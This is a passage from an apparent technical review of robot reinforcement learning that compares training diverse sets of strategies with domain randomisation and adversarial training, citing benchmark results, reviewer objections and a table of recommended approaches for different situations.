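|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Franka Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Grasping tissue from either of two sides | 1.47 | 2.27 |

Policies that predict a single action were competitive on the first four sets, which come from standard simulated benchmarks. A diffusion policy may still do better on such tasks, but not necessarily because it represents several strategies. The LIBERO demonstrations offered almost no alternative strategies to build on, which may also help explain why DRIVE's gains for π0 were smaller on LIBERO-Plus than on the other benchmarks.

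These averages can hide a few important choices. If one state in 20 has two strategies and the rest have one, the average is only 1.05. A robot may need to choose between left and right once, at the start of a task, and then have one sensible action at each later step.

A physical surgical robot performed the tissue task. A policy that predicted one average action reached between the two grasping points and never succeeded. Another policy learned only one of the two grasps and succeeded 85% of the time. Datres and colleagues conclude that a policy can succeed without learning every strategy in its demonstrations. The tests did not block either grasp, so they don't show what the policy lost by learning only one.

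A policy that represents several strategies can also produce failed actions that lie between them. Suppose a policy turns normally distributed noise into a sideways movement, and any movement between −0.5 and 0.5 metres hits a tree. If the movement increases by 2 metres per unit of noise, about 20% of samples hit the tree. At 20 metres per unit, only 2% do, but the network must then learn to switch very abruptly from one side to the other. On the two artificial tasks with 16 strategies, generative policies found nearly all the strategies but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time.

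Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, argue that a policy should be random only where the task offers a real choice. Their policy starts each sequence of actions from a mixture of noise and the robot's recent movements:

$$a_0 = (1 - w)\,a_{\text{past}} + w\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $w$, between 0 and 1, is a learned weight for each dimension of the action. Training raises $w$ where similar past movements led to varied actions in the demonstrations, and tends to lower it elsewhere. For example, $w$ is high at a fork in a path and low in a narrow gap. The policy also uses fewer refinement steps when $w$ is low.

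On four physical tasks, MARS raised average success by 16.67% over a policy that always started from pure noise. It kept a similar or better balance between strategies and cut the time to choose actions from about 28 to 5 milliseconds. This is evidence against adding variety at every step, but MARS still keeps different strategies where the demonstrations diverge.

Jia and colleagues did not test perturbations, which may force the policy to choose between strategies at points where the demonstrations contained no choice. If a new obstacle appears in the middle of a straight path, MARS may have learned to keep $w$ low there and continue its recent movement. More varied strategies would help only if some of them went around the obstacle.

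## How diversity compares with training on the perturbations themselves

Most of the agents described so far learned their strategies in one unchanged environment. An engineer who can simulate a slippery floor or a weak motor could instead train a single policy under those conditions, and that policy might cope without any trials. The case for learning several strategies is therefore strongest when this more direct approach is impossible or misses some perturbations.

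### Domain randomisation

For domain randomisation, the designer chooses a distribution $p$ from which the simulator draws its physical parameters $\xi$, such as mass and friction, at the start of each training episode. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\bigl[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $J$ is its expected return in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. The formula takes an average over environments, whereas Kumar and colleagues' objective takes the worst case. It also has no inner maximum, because there is only one policy to use.

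Suppose that a tree in the forest blocks the left path in half of the training episodes and the right path in the other half. An agent that must commit to a route in advance would average 0.41 on the left path, 0.39 on the right path and 0.55 on the road. It would learn to take the road and would keep taking it even when no tree had fallen.

An agent that can turn back does better, averaging about 0.71, because if it meets the tree after 12 steps on the left path, it still earns 0.61 by going back and taking the right path. Randomised training can therefore produce a policy that reacts within an episode, which a set of fixed routes cannot do. But if the tree stays where it is, this agent makes the same detour in every episode, while few-shot adaptation would settle on the right path and earn 0.78.

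Memory can narrow that gap. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and transferred better to a real robot than policies without it. For example, a robot with memory can work out from its last few steps that the floor is slippery, and adjust.

Some changes give no such clues. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that must put a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs and the farther one takes any. The robot can judge the strength of its own motors after a few movements, but it cannot judge the peg's size without trying to insert it. The paper's method estimates what it can and stays cautious about the rest. It had better worst-case performance than methods that did only one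 of these.

### What the designer has to know

Domain randomisation has worked on physical robots. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) lists a drone that flew on a policy trained in randomised simulations and a robot hand that handled a Rubik's Cube. But success depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the randomised parameters, and *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) notes that most successful projects used real-world data to choose them. An automatic version widens each range once the policy performs well enough within it, but someone still has to list the parameters that may vary.

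The range of training perturbations can be too narrow to include the change the robot actually meets, or so wide that the policy becomes overcautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that an overcautious policy may move conservatively even on the unchanged robot, which matters most for fast or precise tasks.

A small experiment in *GzDRL* (2026) had a simulated drone balance a pendulum. One policy trained with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times randomly varied by up to 10%, while another trained with them fixed. In 1,000 test episodes with random parameters, the randomised policy averaged 643, compared with 440 for the other. It scored 7% lower during training, but the two policies were training under different conditions, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure how much randomisation reduced performance.

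Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested how wide the randomisation ranges should be. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, with no randomisation or with one of four range widths. For mass, the narrowest range was 15% either side of normal, and the widest was 0.5 to 1.8 times normal. They then ran each policy, with no trial runs beforehand, in 15 environments close to the original and 15 farther from it.

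Narrow randomisation often helped in the nearby environments, and widening it could undo some of the gain. In the more distant environments, the two widest ranges covered every test condition but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, narrow randomisation did well even though the test conditions lay outside its range.

Hamed and colleagues suggest that randomising over a wide range of conditions makes the task harder to learn and leaves less experience for each condition. Training a set of strategies has a similar drawback, since the strategies also have to share the available experience. The randomisation results come from the best training run for each setting, so they show what randomisation can achieve more than what it typically achieves. If wide ranges make training less reliable, these results would not show it.

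### Adversarial training

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), an adversary learns to push the robot with limited force and earns reward when the robot does badly. The policy and the adversary train in alternating blocks, so the pushes concentrate on the policy's current weaknesses. The designer has to decide where the adversary may push and how hard, but doesn't need to give a range for every physical parameter.

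In another version, the adversary interferes with the robot's actions. If the policy chooses action $a$ and the adversary chooses $\bar a$, the robot carries out

$$(1-\epsilon)\,a + \epsilon\,\bar a$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the adversary's strength. If the policy outputs a motor command of 1 and the adversary outputs −1, the resulting command is 0.6 when $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and 0.98 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01. This version does not require a simulator with adjustable physics.

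Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, compared these two adversary strengths. The strong adversary clearly lowered the original return of a simulated hopper and cheetah, while the weak one did not. After changes such as a different body mass, policies trained against the strong adversary usually did better relative to their original return. Relative scores favour policies with a lower original return, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Return also fell unevenly as $\epsilon$ rose, which makes a good value hard to find, so Liu and colleagues propose adjusting $\epsilon$ automatically during training.

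### How well robust training works now

RobustRLlib, published in October 2026, is the broadest recent test of these methods. In its main comparison, Chen and colleagues trained policies with 14 robust and 6 standard methods, five times each, and tested them under 220 perturbations. The policies were frozen during testing and had no trial runs. A score of 0 usually corresponds to a random policy, and 100 to an expert or another strong reference.

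Robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of change and by 5.1 at the strongest. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. For the walking robots, the mildest level altered gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the strongest by 40%. The domain-randomised policy for these robots had trained on changes of up to 10%, so the three stronger levels were outside its training range.

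The shrinking lead may not conflict with DOMiNO, whose advantage appeared only under large changes, because DOMiNO's advantage was measured as a ratio. A lead can shrink in points while growing as a ratio. If scores fall from 80 against 70 to 20 against 15, the lead shrinks from 10 points to 5 but grows from 14% to 33%.

Part of the robust methods' lead also came from the algorithms they were built on. The table compares each kind of method with the average of all six standard methods and, where possible, with its own underlying algorithm. Online methods learn by acting in the environment, and offline methods learn from a fixed set of recordings.

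| Kind of robust method | Lead over standard methods | Lead over own underlying algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Online, changes the policy's inputs or learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Offline, learns a generative model of the dynamics | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Offline, alters the recorded data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |

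Domain randomisation and RARL are in the first row, which has the largest gain over the underlying algorithms. That gain is also easier to interpret than the second row's, because two of the three methods in the second row trained for about 5 million steps while their underlying algorithm trained for only 2 million.

The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. In separate tests on the hopper, domain randomisation did best under changed physics, as expected, but also under delays. A method that combined memory with an adversary acting on the sensors did best under both sensor and action errors. Wibowo and colleagues likewise found that no method did best under every kind of change. When several changes acted at once, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their original scores.

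A policy can also maintain its performance while putting too much strain on the robot. In a drawer-opening task, one domain-randomised policy matched the 99.6% success rate of a method with a safety penalty. But it exceeded the joint-strain limit in every episode, while the method with the penalty stayed within the limit 84% of the time.

None of the 17 robust methods in RobustRLlib trains a diverse set of strategies. The library's results can therefore serve as baselines for such a set, but they don't show whether it could beat them.

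### The reviewers' objection to SMERL

In the published 2020 reviews of Kumar and colleagues' paper, the reviewer who suspected that the tests had been designed to suit SMERL was not convinced that SMERL improved on domain randomisation or adversarial training. The reviewer also asked how each strategy had performed, and how far the selected one fell short of a policy trained directly in the changed environment.

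Kumar and colleagues replied that their assumption would not hold in every real problem, and promised a test in which SMERL should fail, such as one with many obstacles. They also gave returns for individual strategies on the cheetah's obstacle test. At one height, the return of the strategy that was best in training fell from −72 to −653, while another strategy's return stayed at −86. These returns conflict with the paper's final results for the same test, in which the strategy that was best in training stayed the best at every height. Without that conflict, they would be good evidence for keeping alternative strategies.

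The reply did not address domain randomisation. The reviewer welcomed the clearer account of when SMERL should work but kept the original score, citing limited applicability and novelty.

The paper included an adversarially trained policy, which did worse than the ordinary one on obstacles. Another reviewer objected that its training conditions were unclear, which matters because the robustness of such a policy depends on the adversary's settings. So a weak result with one adversary is not strong evidence against adversarial training in general.

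Kumar and colleagues give a different justification in their abstract. Designers may be unable to create perturbations for training, or may not know which ones they can use without losing performance. This is a good reason to want an alternative, but it doesn't show that diversity is better when both methods are available.

Later work has answered the first part of the objection better than the second. Zahavy and colleagues chose DOMiNO's settings without using any perturbed robots and still found gains under large changes, so the benefit does not depend on tests designed around the method. But their walker gained nothing on stairs, which supports the reviewer's doubts about how widely the approach applies.

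The main diversity studies still don't compare diversity with randomisation. Xu and colleagues argue that randomisation requires expert knowledge and trial and error, and may produce overcautious policies, but they compared DiR only with other diversity methods and ordinary training.

### Comparing and combining the approaches

A fair comparison would give both approaches the same amount of training experience and the same number of trials. It should therefore include a set of separately trained, domain-randomised policies as well as a single one. It should also test perturbations both inside and outside the randomised ranges. We know of no published experiment that does this, although one may exist.

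The nearest experiments combine randomised training with some form of adaptation. *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (2020) compared policies with and without randomisation, and with and without adaptation in the changed environment. Combining the two usually gave the best results. Randomising parameters between 70% and 130% of their normal values helped a good deal inside that range but not far outside it. The adaptation adjusted one policy's behaviour and did not choose among several strategies.

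*Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) is closer to a latent-conditioned set. A robot learned to imitate animal movements under randomised dynamics, with a latent input that the researchers could adjust after deployment. In 100 simulated environments drawn from wider ranges than those in training, the adaptive policies achieved higher returns than policies trained with randomisation but not adapted, usually after relatively few episodes. Only the adaptive policies had those extra episodes, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the latent input from that of the additional trials. The latent input also encoded how to respond to different dynamics, and training did not reward differences between its settings.

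Kaushik and colleagues' hockey experiment is the clearest evidence that randomisation can improve a diverse repertoire. The repertoire built under several levels of friction was safer and got more reward than the one built under a single level. The experiment did not include a single policy trained with randomisation on the same number of trials, which might have done nearly as well.

### Which approach suits which situation

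The table assumes that a change lasts long enough to make any permitted trials worthwhile. The recommendations draw on separate experiments because no study has covered all of these situations.

| Could designers simulate the change in training? | Are trials possible afterwards? | What does the change affect? | Best-supported approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One strategy or all | Randomised or adversarial training |
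| Yes | Yes | One strategy or all | Randomised training plus adaptation |
| No | Yes | Some strategies | A diverse set |
| No | Yes | Every strategy | Retraining or a new plan |
| No | No | One strategy or all | Modest randomisation, with weak evidence |

Designers usually foresee only some of the changes a policy will face. Suppose a policy trained on randomised perturbations keeps 80% of its return under changes its designers foresaw and 30% under others, while a set of diverse strategies keeps 60% under both after a few trials. The randomised policy is better on average only if its designers foresaw more than 60% of the changes. They are unlikely to know this share, which is a reason to combine the methods when the training budget allows.

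A diverse set of strategies has another advantage when perturbations are rare. The robot can use its best strategy until something goes wrong, whereas a policy trained on randomised perturbations may be overly cautious and earn a lower return even under normal conditions. But this advantage depends on diversity training not making the best strategy worse, and on the robot surviving while it tries the alternatives.

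A set of strategies can also help with a change that designers foresaw, if different versions of the change need different behaviour and the robot cannot tell in time which version it faces. A single policy would then have to compromise, like the agent that takes the road because either forest path may be blocked.

Designers without an adjustable simulator can still train against an adversary that interferes with the robot's actions, or have the physical robot learn several strategies, as URSA did. Both require training on the real robot, which the adversary could cause to fall.

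Diversity helps least when a change affects every strategy, as stronger gravity or a failed camera might. If designers can simulate the change, they can train a policy to compensate for it, for example by pushing harder with each leg under stronger gravity. A set of gaits learned under normal gravity may not include one that compensates this way, no matter how many trials the robot has.
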